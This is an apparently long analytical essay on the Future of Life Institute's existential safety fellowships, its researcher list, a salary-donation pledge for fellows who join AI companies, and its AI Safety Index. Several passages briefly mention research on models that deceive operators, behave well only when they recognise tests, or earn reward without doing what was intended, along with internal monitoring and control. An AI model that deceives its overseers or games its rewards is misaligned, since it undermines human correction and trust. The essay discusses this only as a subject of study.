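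The plan condition could explain some of this. In her FLI profile, Zhijing Jin presents the paper on democracy and authoritarianism as research on how AI might enable authoritarian rule. If AI helped a regime hold power over the whole world forever, humanity's potential would be permanently curtailed, though the permanence would have to be part of the plan. Jin doesn't make that argument in the profile, and she offers no similar link for the paper on content moderation.

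Her research looked different when she won. In 2022, Jones described it as promoting language technology "for social good" and connecting it with the study of causes and effects. An earlier version of FLI's profile *Zhijing Jin* related this to two standard terms in alignment research. Jin wanted to make language models more robust and explainable as part of "inner alignment" (roughly, whether a system adopts the objective its developers trained it on), and to make them share human values as part of "outer alignment" (whether that objective was the right one). Her work therefore had some connection to existential safety from the start, but quite a general one. She may have set out a proper plan in her research statement, which isn't public.

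Her later career probably explains more. Jin now runs a laboratory, and other people are first authors on 10 of the 11 papers. FLI did not choose those people or approve their subjects. Jin is first author on the remaining paper, about how people decide when to make exceptions to moral rules. It appeared at a conference in 2022, the year her fellowship began. Since authors submit conference papers months in advance, she had probably done most of the work before FLI paid for anything.

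FLI also seems to have compiled the list rather casually. It put Jin's papers under the heading "AI Safety Papers", using the broad term that its definition was meant to replace. It lists nothing for 12 of the 17 PhD fellows. On the postdoctoral page, it wrote "No results to show yet", although Lubana alone had papers at several major conferences in 2025. FLI most likely posted what a few fellows sent in and never checked it against the definition. This is an inference, but unlike the plan condition, it explains both the gaps and the odd inclusions.

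If that is right, the three papers are weak evidence of whom FLI would fund. The choice of Jin in 2022 is better evidence. The panel had nearly 100 applications and a definition that excludes much research for social good, yet it picked Jin, whose subject FLI itself summarised as being for social good. The panel evidently read the definition generously, at least for a strong candidate.

### The objection to requiring an adviser

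Most of the fellows use methods familiar to any machine-learning department. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, argued that the adviser rule makes this likely. The commenter thought that the core problems of aligning artificial general intelligence need new approaches that no journal, conference or professor can judge, and that students who must first find a willing professor will drift towards work that professors already know how to assess.

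The commenter also doubted that a professor's confirmation means much, because academics have an incentive to promise whatever brings in students and money. The commenter knew about a dozen professors on FLI's community list at least slightly, and estimated that "maybe 1.5ish" of them would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work. A student might never find out which ones. The commenter also objected to FLI's request for a technical specification, because nobody can yet specify a really new idea, and wanted funders to state openly that the money was not meant to please academics.

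The commenter admitted that the figure of one and a half professors is only an impression, but the incentive is real. Universities judge professors partly by their students' success, so an adviser wants a student to publish well and get a good job. This helps a student who is improving a known interpretability method more than one who wants to spend three years working out what it means for a machine to have a goal, and who may have nothing to publish at the end.

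There is still a good case for the rule, which the commenter called "extremely reasonable (even necessary)". An adviser has much power over what a student works on and when she can graduate. Without a promise of support, FLI could fund a student for five years only for her to work on her adviser's image-recognition project. The promise may be easy for the professor to make, but the student can point to it when they disagree. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that paying young researchers with no questions asked would work if they lacked mentors, useful feedback or access to advanced models.

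The rule is also less strict than the objection suggests. Advisers have to support existential safety research, but they don't have to be experts in it or approve a particular method. FLI's definition of that research includes arguing that the field is working on the wrong problems. Oesterheld won a fellowship with an unusual subject, and so did Stiennon, who studied agent foundations. But both worked at centres that specialise in such subjects, so their cases don't show that an unconventional student could win a fellowship elsewhere.

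The rejected applications would help settle the matter by showing whether people with stranger ideas applied and failed or never applied. But dropping the rule would do little for a student whom no professor wants to supervise. Even with FLI's money, she would need a supervisor to get her PhD, so a grant to work outside a university would suit her better.

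## The public list of existential safety researchers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps a public list of faculty and other researchers on its *AI Existential Safety Community* page. Students who need a professor's support can look there, and FLI advises people considering a fellowship to use the list to find a mentor. FLI's requirements for members are looser than those for fellows. One member proves theorems about whether people could control very capable machines, and another looks for errors in computer readings of heart scans.

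### How researchers join and what they get

Researchers apply through the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants portal. In a notice there titled *AI Existential Safety Membership Community*, FLI invites applications from any AI researcher who wants AGI, "if ever developed", to be safe and beneficial. FLI reviews applications three times a year and publishes a profile of everyone it accepts, with their research interests and contact details. Fellows become members automatically.

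FLI offers faculty members "free" students and postdocs, but the money comes from the Buterin Fellowships, and the student still has to win one. Joining the list makes it more likely that a good applicant will contact a professor. If that applicant wins, the professor gets a student for five years without having to find money for the stipend or tuition.

The list is useful to applicants because of the adviser rule. A professor who has already endorsed existential safety in public will probably confirm support for it more readily than one who has never heard the term. Jacob Steinhardt, David Krueger, Vincent Conitzer and Max Tegmark are all on the list, and between them they advised or hosted at least six of the 21 fellows. But all four were well known before FLI listed them, so their students may have found them without the list. Tegmark is also FLI's founder and chair, according to its *Our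 people* page.

The listed faculty work in far more places than the fellows do. Of the 64 faculty listed in November 2026, 36 were in the United States, 11 in Britain and 17 in eight other countries. Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford and MIT had only 10 of the 64 faculty but 15 of the 21 fellows. Canada and Australia together had ten listed faculty and no fellows. A professor at a less famous university can join the list fairly easily, but so far has had little prospect of getting a funded student as a result. In November 2026 FLI was still advertising the funding to professors, although it took no fellowship applications that autumn.

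Members can also apply for up to $3,000 a year in travel money if they have no other funds for the trip. The trip must be to visit another member or attend an event focused on AI existential safety. FLI decides at the end of each month and says it will turn down a suitable trip only to avoid sending many people to the same event. It pays for economy flights and up to $75 a day for meals, but not for alcohol. After the trip, members must send a very brief report and anything the trip produced, such as slides, or they get no more travel money.

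These travel rules are stricter about subject matter than FLI's invitation to join. The member who works on heart scans could get FLI to pay for a conference on existential safety but not for one on radiology. This gives members a small incentive to move towards existential safety, which fits FLI's stated aim for the list of bringing existing researchers together and encouraging new people to enter the field. FLI also invites members to conferences and other events.

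### Growth and turnover

In April 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* page listed 34 faculty and 50 other researchers. By November 2026, it listed 64 faculty, including all 34 from 2024.

Not all of the 30 additions were new to FLI. FLI listed Fazl Barez of Oxford among the other researchers in 2024 and added him to the faculty list only after September 2026, when that list had 63 names. Zhijing Jin had been a fellow before she became a professor. FLI also uses "faculty" loosely, to include a senior researcher, the leader of a research group and a lecturer at an observatory.

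The first eight researchers alphabetically on the 2024 list were also still there in 2026, and four new names had been added in the same part of the alphabet. FLI had chosen at least two classes of fellows by April 2024, but none of those fellows was among the 84 people on the page. Fellows became members automatically, but evidently this didn't guarantee them a place on the public list.

FLI invited researchers to join in October 2021. It took about two and a half years to gather the first 34 faculty and about as long to add the next 30, so the list grew by roughly one person a month throughout, while public concern about AI grew enormously. The number of names probably depends more on who hears about the list and applies than on how many academics are worried.

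The fact that nobody left is weak evidence of commitment, because a member who loses interest has no particular reason to ask FLI to remove a profile, and FLI does not always notice when members move. FLI's profile of Samuel Bowman lists him as an assistant professor at New York University who is open to co-advising students interested in the risks of more capable models. According to Bowman's own website, he is officially an associate professor there but is on long-term leave and works at the AI company Anthropic. The Foresight Institute's biography *Samuel Bowman* refers to "when I was active at NYU". A student who relied on the FLI profile could waste an application.

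FLI does update some entries. It lists the philosopher Steve Petersen by his current title, professor, while an older copy of his profile listed him as an associate professor. Michael Noetel's entry still reads "Associate Professor from 2025", which must predate his promotion.

### Two questions for every member

Each profile consists mainly of the member's answers to two questions from FLI, which asks "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" and then requests at least one example of related research interests. Older profiles use the phrase "relevant to" existential safety and newer ones use "related to", but the change makes little difference. Members do not have to show that their research addresses a probable route to catastrophe or could reduce the risk to extremely low levels.

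The answers of 31 members, 21 of them faculty, illustrate how people have interpreted the questions. These members are not a random sample, so their answers don't show what share of the list does research that FLI would fund.

Members give very different reasons for caring about AI existential safety. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, cites "very selfish reasons", saying he doesn't want advanced AI to harm him, his family or, at the widest, the multiverse. Lucy Farnik of Bristol had planned to earn money and give it away, but changed career after concluding that AI was by far the most likely cause of human extinction in the near future. Samuel Albanie of Cambridge is more cautious, and thinks it prudent to put some effort into the risks of further AI progress unless physics rules that progress out.

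Muhammad Chaudhry of University College London thinks that even a chance below 0.01% would be worth every effort to avoid. The basic point is reasonable, since even a small chance of killing everyone amounts to many deaths on average, but "every effort" is too strong. Jobst Heitzig, of a research institute in Potsdam, left climate research in 2023, frustrated that a vast literature had led to so little collective action. Aysajan Eziz, a management scientist at Western University in Canada, wrote that joining "isn't about saving humanity single-handedly" and is attracted partly by the intellectual puzzles.

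None of these motives would determine whether FLI's definition covers a person's work. Chaudhry could do excellent analytic research while thinking extinction very unlikely, and someone terrified of extinction could work on a method that does nothing to prevent it.

### Members whose research fits the definition

"How does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?", a chapter co-written by the Toronto philosopher Karina Vold, is a clear example of analytic research. It defines an existential risk and critically examines three reasons for thinking that AI poses one: people might fail to control it, a race to build it might disrupt the world, or someone might turn it into a weapon. She worked on it in 2019, when in her view philosophers and other academics still needed convincing that there was a risk at all.

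Vold is also interested in what evidence supports "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist interruption. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers in Sweden, works on the theory behind this idea. If the evidence turned out to be weak, one of the best-known routes to catastrophe would look less probable. FLI wants analytic researchers to produce findings of this kind.

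Riley Harris of Oxford is writing a paper about existential risk "in the absence of a singularity". Several arguments that AI could cause human extinction assume an AI that repeatedly improves itself and quickly becomes far more capable than people, and Harris considers the danger without that assumption. Harris also groups permanent totalitarianism and disempowerment with extinction, which is close to FLI's idea of lost potential.

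Michael Hippke, the observatory lecturer, studies how to confine a dangerous AI and how fast AI might advance if a new program could immediately exploit large amounts of existing hardware. He also asks whether progress might stall because of Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. His work on the pace of progress concerns the likelihood and speed of a catastrophe, so it fits the analytic clause well, and his work on confinement fits the technical one. Readers couldn't infer these interests from his job title, which is a good argument for letting researchers describe their own interests.

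Jacob Steinhardt has written several position papers setting out research problems in AI safety, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". These closely match FLI's first example of analytic research, provided the papers argue that solving the problems would reduce existential risk. His current projects, which range from interpretability to economic side effects, would need to be judged separately.

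Yampolskiy studies whether there are theoretical limits on how well people can explain, predict and control advanced systems. If he could prove that nobody can control a sufficiently intelligent machine, research on better ways to control one would be misguided, and FLI counts arguments of that kind as existential safety research. He also analyses past AI accidents, but these are mostly non-existential, so for this work to count he would have to explain what they reveal about larger ones.

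Paul Salmon, an Australian specialist in human factors (how people and machines work together), leads a government-funded project on two imaginary AGI systems. "The Executor" controls uncrewed combat aircraft, and "MILTON" manages road traffic. His team models what could go wrong with each and recommends controls. The MILTON work differs from preventing car crashes, which FLI gives as an example of excluded research, because Salmon is studying a general intelligence that manages traffic. The project's weakness is that the risks his team finds depend heavily on how it imagined the two systems, and it is hard to say whether these are among the most probable routes to disaster. Salmon also lists research on safe and usable AI in defence, but gives no existential argument for it.

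Federico Faroldi, a professor of ethics, law and AI at Pavia, is trying to define existential risk precisely enough for risk-management standards to include it. He expects laws such as the European Union's AI Act to adopt those standards. Regulators need work like this before they can require companies to assess the risk, though it doesn't study how a catastrophe would happen.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the technical researchers, wants to rebuild AI on a new foundation so that systems are provably beneficial to humans. This fits FLI's example about objectives and is ambitious enough to suit the requirement of extremely low risk. Russell answered both questions in fewer than 70 words, but a student proposing the same programme would need to write a full research statement.

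Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon gives much more detail. He proves theorems about highly capable agents, in part because nobody should run such agents in the real world to see what they do. He shows that aligning agents with *all* human values would take a very large amount of computation, even if the agents' own computing power were unlimited. He also shows that agents with limited computing power, faced with a huge number of possible situations, will inevitably find ways to earn a reward without doing what people intended.

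Nayebi responds by proposing to align systems with only a small set of values, chosen so that people keep the ability to correct the system or turn it off. He would also concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes would be worst, and give each group of situations its own limits on error. Averages are dangerous because a system that handles 99% of its cases correctly could still fail in every emergency if emergencies make up half a percent of cases. Nayebi's results bear directly on which safeguards are worth attempting, so they meet FLI's qualifier on formalisms.

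Two other theorists explain less about how their work fits the definition. One is Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, who describes her research interests in a single sentence about approaches that would produce provable guarantees of safety. Such guarantees would certainly help bring the risk to very low levels, but the sentence describes a hope for the field more than a project.

Elad Hazan of Princeton is interested in minimising regret in games, "as it pertains to safety and alignment". In this branch of mathematics, a player's regret after T rounds is the total loss it suffered minus the loss it would have suffered from the best single choice, made in hindsight:

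Regret = (ℓ₁(x₁) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)) − min over x of (ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓ_T(x))

Here xₜ is the player's choice in round t, and ℓₜ gives the loss from each possible choice in that round. Suppose a commuter travels for 500 minutes over 20 days, sometimes by bus and sometimes by train, and would have travelled for 440 by always taking the train. The regret is 60 minutes, or three minutes a day. With a good algorithm, the average daily regret approaches zero over time, even if an opponent controls the traffic.

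This might help because a designer who knows that every player keeps its regret low can predict something about how they will behave together, even if some of them are much cleverer than the designer. Hazan believes that people may be able to design mechanisms that keep a superior intelligence aligned, but he doesn't explain how to get from regret to that goal. Open Philanthropy recommended a four-year, $500,000 grant to Princeton to help two of his graduate students explore moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment, so it evidently regarded these as different subjects.

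Interpretability researchers tend to give the fullest accounts of how their work would reduce the risk. Zachary Furman of Melbourne argues that developers shape a model's behaviour through its training data and rewards without understanding how the process works, and so can't predict whether the model will deceive them. Furman, who used to work in aerospace, compares this to deciding how much cargo an aeroplane can carry by "eyeballing it". Furman proposes mathematical tools to measure what a model has learned internally and identify which training data produced it. Furman grants that this is only one of several kinds of progress needed, which is consistent with the definition, since it requires only that research assist in reducing the risk.

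Farnik also wants to monitor the internal states of AI systems while they work on alignment, which she expects to be too difficult for people to solve by hand. Heitzig designs agents whose decision rules are fixed in advance instead of learned. Both accounts are short, but each connects the research to a danger and to someone who might use the result.

Konstantinos Krampis of the City University of New York wants to automate the search for circuits inside language models, so that people can continuously monitor the models for deception. He also hopes this will help establish whether a model could be conscious and whether switching it off would be wrong. He connects AI welfare to existential risk by suggesting that models might become aggressive if people treated them unfairly, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is.

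### Older research under a newer name

Some members describe work they began for reasons other than existential safety. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin helped pioneer training from human feedback in his doctoral dissertation. In his profile, he describes most of his career as alignment research but acknowledges that he was "not explicitly focused on existential risk" in the years after the dissertation.

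This is a fair description of the research, but it leaves out how much more useful the same method made AI systems. Knox openly notes that the method is now a key step in training large language models, but FLI's questions give members no reason to discuss whether their research also advances capabilities.

Knox's later work concerns self-driving cars, FLI's standard example of what doesn't count as existential safety research. He examined published reward functions, the formulas that score a car's behaviour during training. He found that they can give a higher score to a car that crashes 4,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager than to one that stays parked. Suppose a formula gives a car one point per mile and deducts 100 for a crash. A car that crashes every 150 miles nets 50 points over that distance, while a parked car scores zero.

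The same problem would arise if a system running an economy used the formula, because the system would pursue whatever its designers had carelessly rewarded. FLI's plan condition requires this kind of generalisation. A method for making one car brake sooner would be far harder to apply to other systems.

Ethan Perez, whom FLI lists at New York University, makes a similar connection. He wants language models to produce text free of social biases and common misconceptions, a goal that alone resembles the fairness research FLI excludes. But he argues that AI does more harm the further its training objective departs from what people really want, up to existential catastrophe. He hopes to learn lessons about alignment that apply more broadly. Bowman likewise focuses on harms he expects to worsen as models improve. Both begin to outline a plan, but neither shows that a method for reducing today's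 harms would still work on a much more capable system.

### Members who use the term more broadly

Qian Tao of Delft works on medical imaging. In one project, an AI system outlines the heart on an MRI scan, and Tao's method uses entropy to estimate how uncertain the system is, so that a human expert can check doubtful results. If the system gives a 50% chance that a patch of the image belongs to the heart, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. At 99%, it is about 0.08 bits. In another project, Tao builds knowledge of anatomy into the system so that it rejects impossible heart shapes.

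This could prevent serious mistakes in hospitals, and Tao's concern that AI might damage patients' trust in medicine is sensible. But a misread scan is not an existential catastrophe. Tao could argue that a far more powerful system should also recognise its own uncertainty and defer to people, and the profile comes close to this argument when it calls overconfidence a fundamental threat to safety. A fellowship applicant would also have to explain why a method tested on hearts would work on a system that might have reasons to conceal what it knows.

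Niloofar Mireshghallah of Carnegie Mellon argues more deliberately for a broad meaning. She studies whether language models share information only with people who should have it. For instance, a patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer. In one of her tests, GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in situations where people would not. In a later test of models with long-term memory, violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from one to 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers sampled the models' answers repeatedly. She also studies how chatbots that flatter vulnerable people can reinforce their delusions.

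Mireshghallah grew up with government surveillance in Iran and sees both subjects as threats to human freedom, one from outside a person and one from within. She regards the conditions for human flourishing and self-government as "core to existential safety". FLI's definition could cover part of this, as it could Jin's work on authoritarian rule, but the harm would again have to be permanent. Chatbots that leak secrets or encourage delusions do damage, but she would need something like Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms to show how that damage could become irreversible.

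Eziz uses simulations to forecast how language models will affect jobs and productivity, and describes large-scale economic disruption as a potential existential risk. Economies have recovered from terrible depressions, so this seems wrong unless the disruption leads to something worse. Eziz's other example, a concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, is much more plausible. Francesco Ortu of Trieste studies the political biases of language models and fears "potentially irreversible consequences" for society. Irreversibility is the right thing to worry about, although developers can usually change a model's biases.

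Other members barely mention an existential danger. Guanhong Tao of Utah gives examples from general computer security, such as attacks on AI agents. Some of this work could fall under FLI's cybersecurity example if the systems were advanced enough. Michele Neitz, a law professor in San Francisco, worries that policymakers, many of whom are lawyers, don't appreciate the large-scale risks of AI. But for her research she cites a blog post from a project on "democratized AI", and she doesn't explain how the project would make a catastrophe less likely. As described, her project meets neither clause of the definition.

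Other members plainly care about existential risk but work on parts of it that the definition hardly covers. Joel Christoph of the European University Institute asks what international agreements and institutions the world needs to manage AI. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, has worked with the Vatican on AI and is interested in refuges, on Earth and elsewhere, where people could survive a catastrophe. A refuge might save humanity from a pandemic that an AI helped to create, but it would be less useful against a hostile AI that could reach the survivors. Neither project is technical research in the usual sense, so a fellowship reviewer would have to fit them under the analytic clause or turn them down.

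Noetel, a psychologist, is in a similar position. According to the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, his team built a large survey of what Australians think about AI and helped write a public catalogue of AI hazards. His experience of systematically collecting expert judgements could help turn that catalogue into an analysis of the *most probable* ways to reach a catastrophe.

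Dezhi Luo of Michigan studies consciousness and agency, and hopes that understanding them will lead to better ways of evaluating dangerous systems. Steve Petersen of Niagara University works on how a machine could learn values, which fits the example about objectives. He also lists "the line of sentience for physical systems", but doesn't explain how that question bears on human survival.

### The invitation and the definition

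This variety is unsurprising given FLI's broad invitation. On the community page, FLI asks for AI researchers who want AI to be "safe, ethical, and beneficial", which probably every researcher would publicly claim to want. The student with the recidivism model could join on those terms without explaining how her work would apply to advanced AI. FLI does add that AI should remain safe even if it eventually surpasses people at essentially all tasks. This acknowledges the larger danger but doesn't require members to work on it.

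FLI is even more welcoming on its *Our people* page, where it invites people from "economics and law" as well as technical fields such as security and control, a breadth similar to that of its 2015 call for research. In effect, FLI applies the narrow definition it adopted in 2021 to the people it pays, but still welcomes a broader range of people to its list. Members' guest posts on the community page are similarly varied. One is about whether AI agents can learn to be good, and another discusses AI in education and how to keep children safe online.

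A reasonable explanation for treating the two groups differently is that a mistaken fellowship award costs FLI a stipend and tuition for up to five years, while a mistaken listing costs it a web page and perhaps some travel. If FLI hopes to draw people into the field, it makes sense to admit a privacy researcher who is curious about existential risk and see whether she moves closer to the field. An applicant choosing a mentor can also read the profiles and judge for herself.

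A listing is good evidence that a researcher was willing to be publicly listed under the term "existential safety", and that FLI accepted the application. That willingness is significant because Critch remembered a time when researchers avoided talking about extinction at all. But the prospect of funded students and travel money may also have been a reason to join. Members' profiles don't show that FLI measured their work against its definition, let alone that all of it would qualify.

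The looser standard may harm the term more than the list, since researchers adopted "AI existential safety" to avoid the vagueness of "AI safety". On FLI's website, the newer term now covers work on heart scans, office productivity and leaked secrets, in some cases without any argument connecting it to a catastrophe. A newcomer who learned the term from the profiles instead of the definition could easily conclude that it means much the same as "AI safety".

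## How the institute extended existential safety to companies and fellows' employers

FLI's definition includes nothing about a researcher's employer. But by November 2025, FLI was asking new fellows to agree to give away half their pay if they later joined certain AI companies. Since 2024, it has also published a report card that grades those companies on "existential safety", which there means how well the whole company has prepared for advanced AI.

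### The donation pledge

Anyone who wins a Buterin Fellowship must confirm a statement on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) PhD fellowship page. Fellows confirm they are aware of FLI's assessment that moving from the fellowship to certain companies is "a net negative for humanity", even if they join a safety team. The assessment covers any company that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong binding regulation of AI. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

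A fellow agrees that if she takes a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship, she will donate half of her gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, to a charity that she and FLI both accept. She has to know FLI's assessment but doesn't have to agree with it. The next sentence of the agreement nevertheless begins "I therefore agree", which is a little odd, since knowing FLI's assessment isn't by itself a reason to donate.

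The Future of Life Institute had posted the same pledge on its postdoctoral page by 8 November 2025, before that season's deadlines. It isn't clear whether any earlier fellows had to agree to it.

A fellow who finished her PhD and joined OpenAI on a salary of $300,000 would donate $12,500 a month, or $150,000 a year. After 16 months she would have given away $200,000, as much as FLI paid her in stipends over five years. Because the pledge applies to gross pay, the amount she kept would depend heavily on tax. If she paid an average of 30% in tax and got no relief for the donation, she would keep $60,000 a year. With full relief at the same rate, she would keep $105,000.

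Only a job taken within two years triggers the pledge, but FLI set no end date for the donations. Under a literal reading, a fellow who joins OpenAI after 23 months must give away half her pay for as long as she stays, while one who joins after 25 months doesn't have to give away anything. FLI may have meant the donations to stop when the two years are up. A fellow who is set on working at one of these companies has a strong reason to spend the two years somewhere else first.

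The pledge depends on who employs the fellow, so working closely with a company doesn't trigger it. It presumably wouldn't apply to a new fellow who, like Oesterheld, worked with Anthropic while at Redwood Research.

### The same research under a different employer

Whether research meets FLI's definition depends on its content and purpose. The student's project, which used a linear probe to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, would meet the definition at a university and would still meet it if she continued the work for the same purpose on Anthropic's safety team. But FLI would regard her move to Anthropic as harmful overall.

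Both judgements could be right. A chemist might do good research on less harmful cigarettes while helping a tobacco company sell more of them. But the second judgement is about the company and how employing her helps it, which nobody can tell from a research proposal.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hasn't applied this rule to its community list. In November 2026, the list still gave Alex Turner's affiliation as Google DeepMind, one of the five named companies. A student could therefore find a researcher on FLI's list who works for a company she would have to pay to join.

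FLI says the pledge is meant to create a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". The concern is reasonable, because a student who hopes for a very well-paid job may hesitate to publish evidence that her future employer's safety plan won't work, or to support a law that would lower its share price. In its definition, FLI invites researchers to argue that existing agendas are misguided, and AI companies are pursuing some of those agendas. The pledge reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, since half of a $600,000 package is still nearly four times a Buterin postdoc's stipend.

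The pledge doesn't apply to an AI company that campaigned for strict regulation, even though shares in such a company could also bias their owner. This exemption makes sense only if FLI is trying both to prevent conflicts of interest and to keep talented people away from companies it thinks are doing harm.

### Whether safety work inside a company helps

FLI doesn't explain on its fellowship pages why joining a safety team would do more harm than good, and the pledge seems to have drawn little published comment. The best argument against FLI's assessment is that some safety work requires access that outsiders don't have. Anthropic's staff could look inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it thought it was being tested. A university researcher can't do that with a model whose inner workings the company keeps private, or watch how a company uses a new model internally before releasing it.

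FLI evidently wants companies to have people doing this work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, advises xAI to "build a substantial safety team". Yet a recent Buterin fellow who joined that team would have to give away half her pay. FLI could reply that xAI should hire safety researchers but that FLI's own fellows would do more good elsewhere. That position is coherent, but it is narrower than the claim that joining such a team is a net negative for humanity.

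Employees can also push for restraint. Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that staff at four of the five companies asked the US government to help build an AI slowdown. FLI's condition about regulation concerns what the *company* is pushing for, so a fellow who joined to campaign from inside would still have to donate. The appeal is evidence that insiders are willing to speak up, but not that their employers or the government will listen.

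The case for FLI's view is that safety researchers may improve a company's products without gaining any power over what the company does. Ouyang and colleagues' work on human feedback, for instance, made OpenAI's language model far more useful to customers. A safety team can also make a company look responsible, which may help it attract staff and deter regulators.

The index contains some evidence that safety teams lack power. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached specified danger levels. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, describes the companies as "sprinting toward a cliff" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities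 grow* (2026).

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, gave a deeper reason for pessimism in a February 2025 interview with Filan. He compared people trying to control a superintelligence to ten kindergartners who bring in a corporate chief executive to solve their problems. However hard they try, the children can't control the executive, who knows more and is more persuasive. Aguirre said nobody knows whether superintelligence can be controlled. He wanted AGI development to pause, and he wanted no one to build superintelligence without something like a proof of safety. If he is right, a safety researcher at a company racing to build AGI is working on a problem that may have no solution, while her employer assumes that one will be found in time.

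This is a good argument for slowing down, but it doesn't show that she does harm. The companies that broke their promises might have behaved even worse without their safety staff. FLI's assessment is fairly plausible for safety jobs that mostly make a product more pleasant or reliable. It is much less plausible for jobs such as checking whether an unreleased model is trying to deceive the people who run it, but the pledge treats the two alike.

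Anthropic is the most debatable of the five names. In the 2026 index, FLI criticised Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI because their leaders' reassuring public messages didn't match their commercial conduct or their stance on legislation. FLI didn't criticise Anthropic for this, but that is far from showing that Anthropic pushes for strong binding rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but as FLI points out, only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms that others could verify.

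### Existential safety as a grade

The July 2026 edition of the index is the fourth. FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, partly from public documents and partly from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. Existential safety is one of the domains. FLI describes it as a company's preparedness for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, and it has four indicators:

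- **Strategy:** whether a company building AGI has published a credible, detailed plan for avoiding catastrophe, including how it would control its systems and what governance it would need.
- **Internal monitoring and control:** whether it has technical means to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour when its own staff use a model.
- **Technical research:** whether it publishes work relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability or tests for dangerous abilities.
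- **Outside research:** whether it supports independent researchers with money, mentoring, collaboration or access to its models.

Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for existential safety, and Google DeepMind got a D. The other six companies (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) failed. FLI's written summary, that no company exceeds a C-, is true but slightly generous, because the highest grade on the scorecard is a D+. Anthropic still ranked first overall with a C+, because the overall grade averages six domains and it got a B+ for sharing information.

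It is hard to tell how much each indicator contributed, because reviewers could weight the four as they liked, not every reviewer graded every domain, and FLI averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. According to FLI, the reviewers' comments said that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy", but placed them above the rest for their record of research and support for outsiders. Research of the kind FLI's fellowships pay for therefore seems to have raised these companies' grades from an F to a D or D+.

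The main difference from the fellowship definition is that a company's grade depends on whether it has a credible plan for putting research results together. Under the fellowship definition, a thesis qualifies if it could, with luck, help bring the risk down to extremely low levels. A company could publish a hundred papers that each met this standard and still get a poor grade because it had no such plan. It can also earn credit for things that aren't research, such as giving a university access to its model.

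One reviewer considered interpretability inadequate as a company's *primary* strategy because "detection is not prevention". A probe may reveal that a model is planning to deceive its operators, but somebody still has to stop the model's release. The reviewer also complained that studying a model's internals ignores the circumstances in which people use it, and that such methods deal with most problems when they need to deal with all of them. These criticisms don't make interpretability a bad thesis topic, but they do mean that a company shouldn't present a collection of such theses as a plan.

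Another criticism fits the definition less well. A reviewer objected to relying mainly on alignment, saying that the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably come from alignment working "too well". A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions or helps a hacker may be doing what the user wants. Critch made a similar distinction between alignment and existential safety in 2020. But suicides linked to chatbots are terrible without being existential catastrophes, so a fellowship applicant who used them as her main example would have to meet the plan condition.

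The index also uses a looser threshold, because in this domain FLI refers to "extreme" and "catastrophic" risks as well as existential ones. A company could therefore get credit for preparing for a disaster from which humanity would recover. FLI also includes governance under strategy, although governance doesn't appear in the definition's technical examples. These choices suit a report card because a company that deploys AI to millions of people has duties that a PhD student doesn't have.

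Others have stretched the term further. The headline of Kulp's (2025) article for Fortune and Tech Brew, *It's 'kind of jarring'*, calls the whole report card "an existential safety index", although the other five domains of the current edition cover things like user privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content and whistleblower protection. Kulp reports that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had also done very badly in the previous edition.

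The graders are independent of the companies, but four of the seven named by the Future of Life Institute are on its own list of existential safety researchers: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous". Russell granted that the industry's safety staff do some good work, but he thought the race had become more extreme. Graders who doubted that AI could threaten humanity might grade differently, but they seem unlikely to give high marks to companies that say they are building something dangerous and have no detailed plan for controlling it.

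### Buterin's objection to political campaigning

FLI uses both the pledge and the index to try to influence companies, which was not its main work when it started. Aguirre told Filan that FLI began "as a more academic group" that funded technical research and brought together people who weren't yet talking to one another. By February 2025 it was still supporting some technical research but doing much more on policy. He traced its stronger advocacy to its early 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which went directly against the aims of the major companies. The fellowships remained FLI's contribution to building the field of technical safety.

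Vitalik Buterin, for whom the fellowships are named, objected to the political side of this change in a post on X on 13 March 2026. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*, he wrote that FLI had persuaded him in 2021 with a plan to address biological, nuclear and AI risks, promote peace and help people find out the truth. He had thought FLI could sell only about $10–25 million of the Shiba Inu tokens he gave it, but it raised around $500 million, roughly 20 times the size of the grants programme it announced that year.

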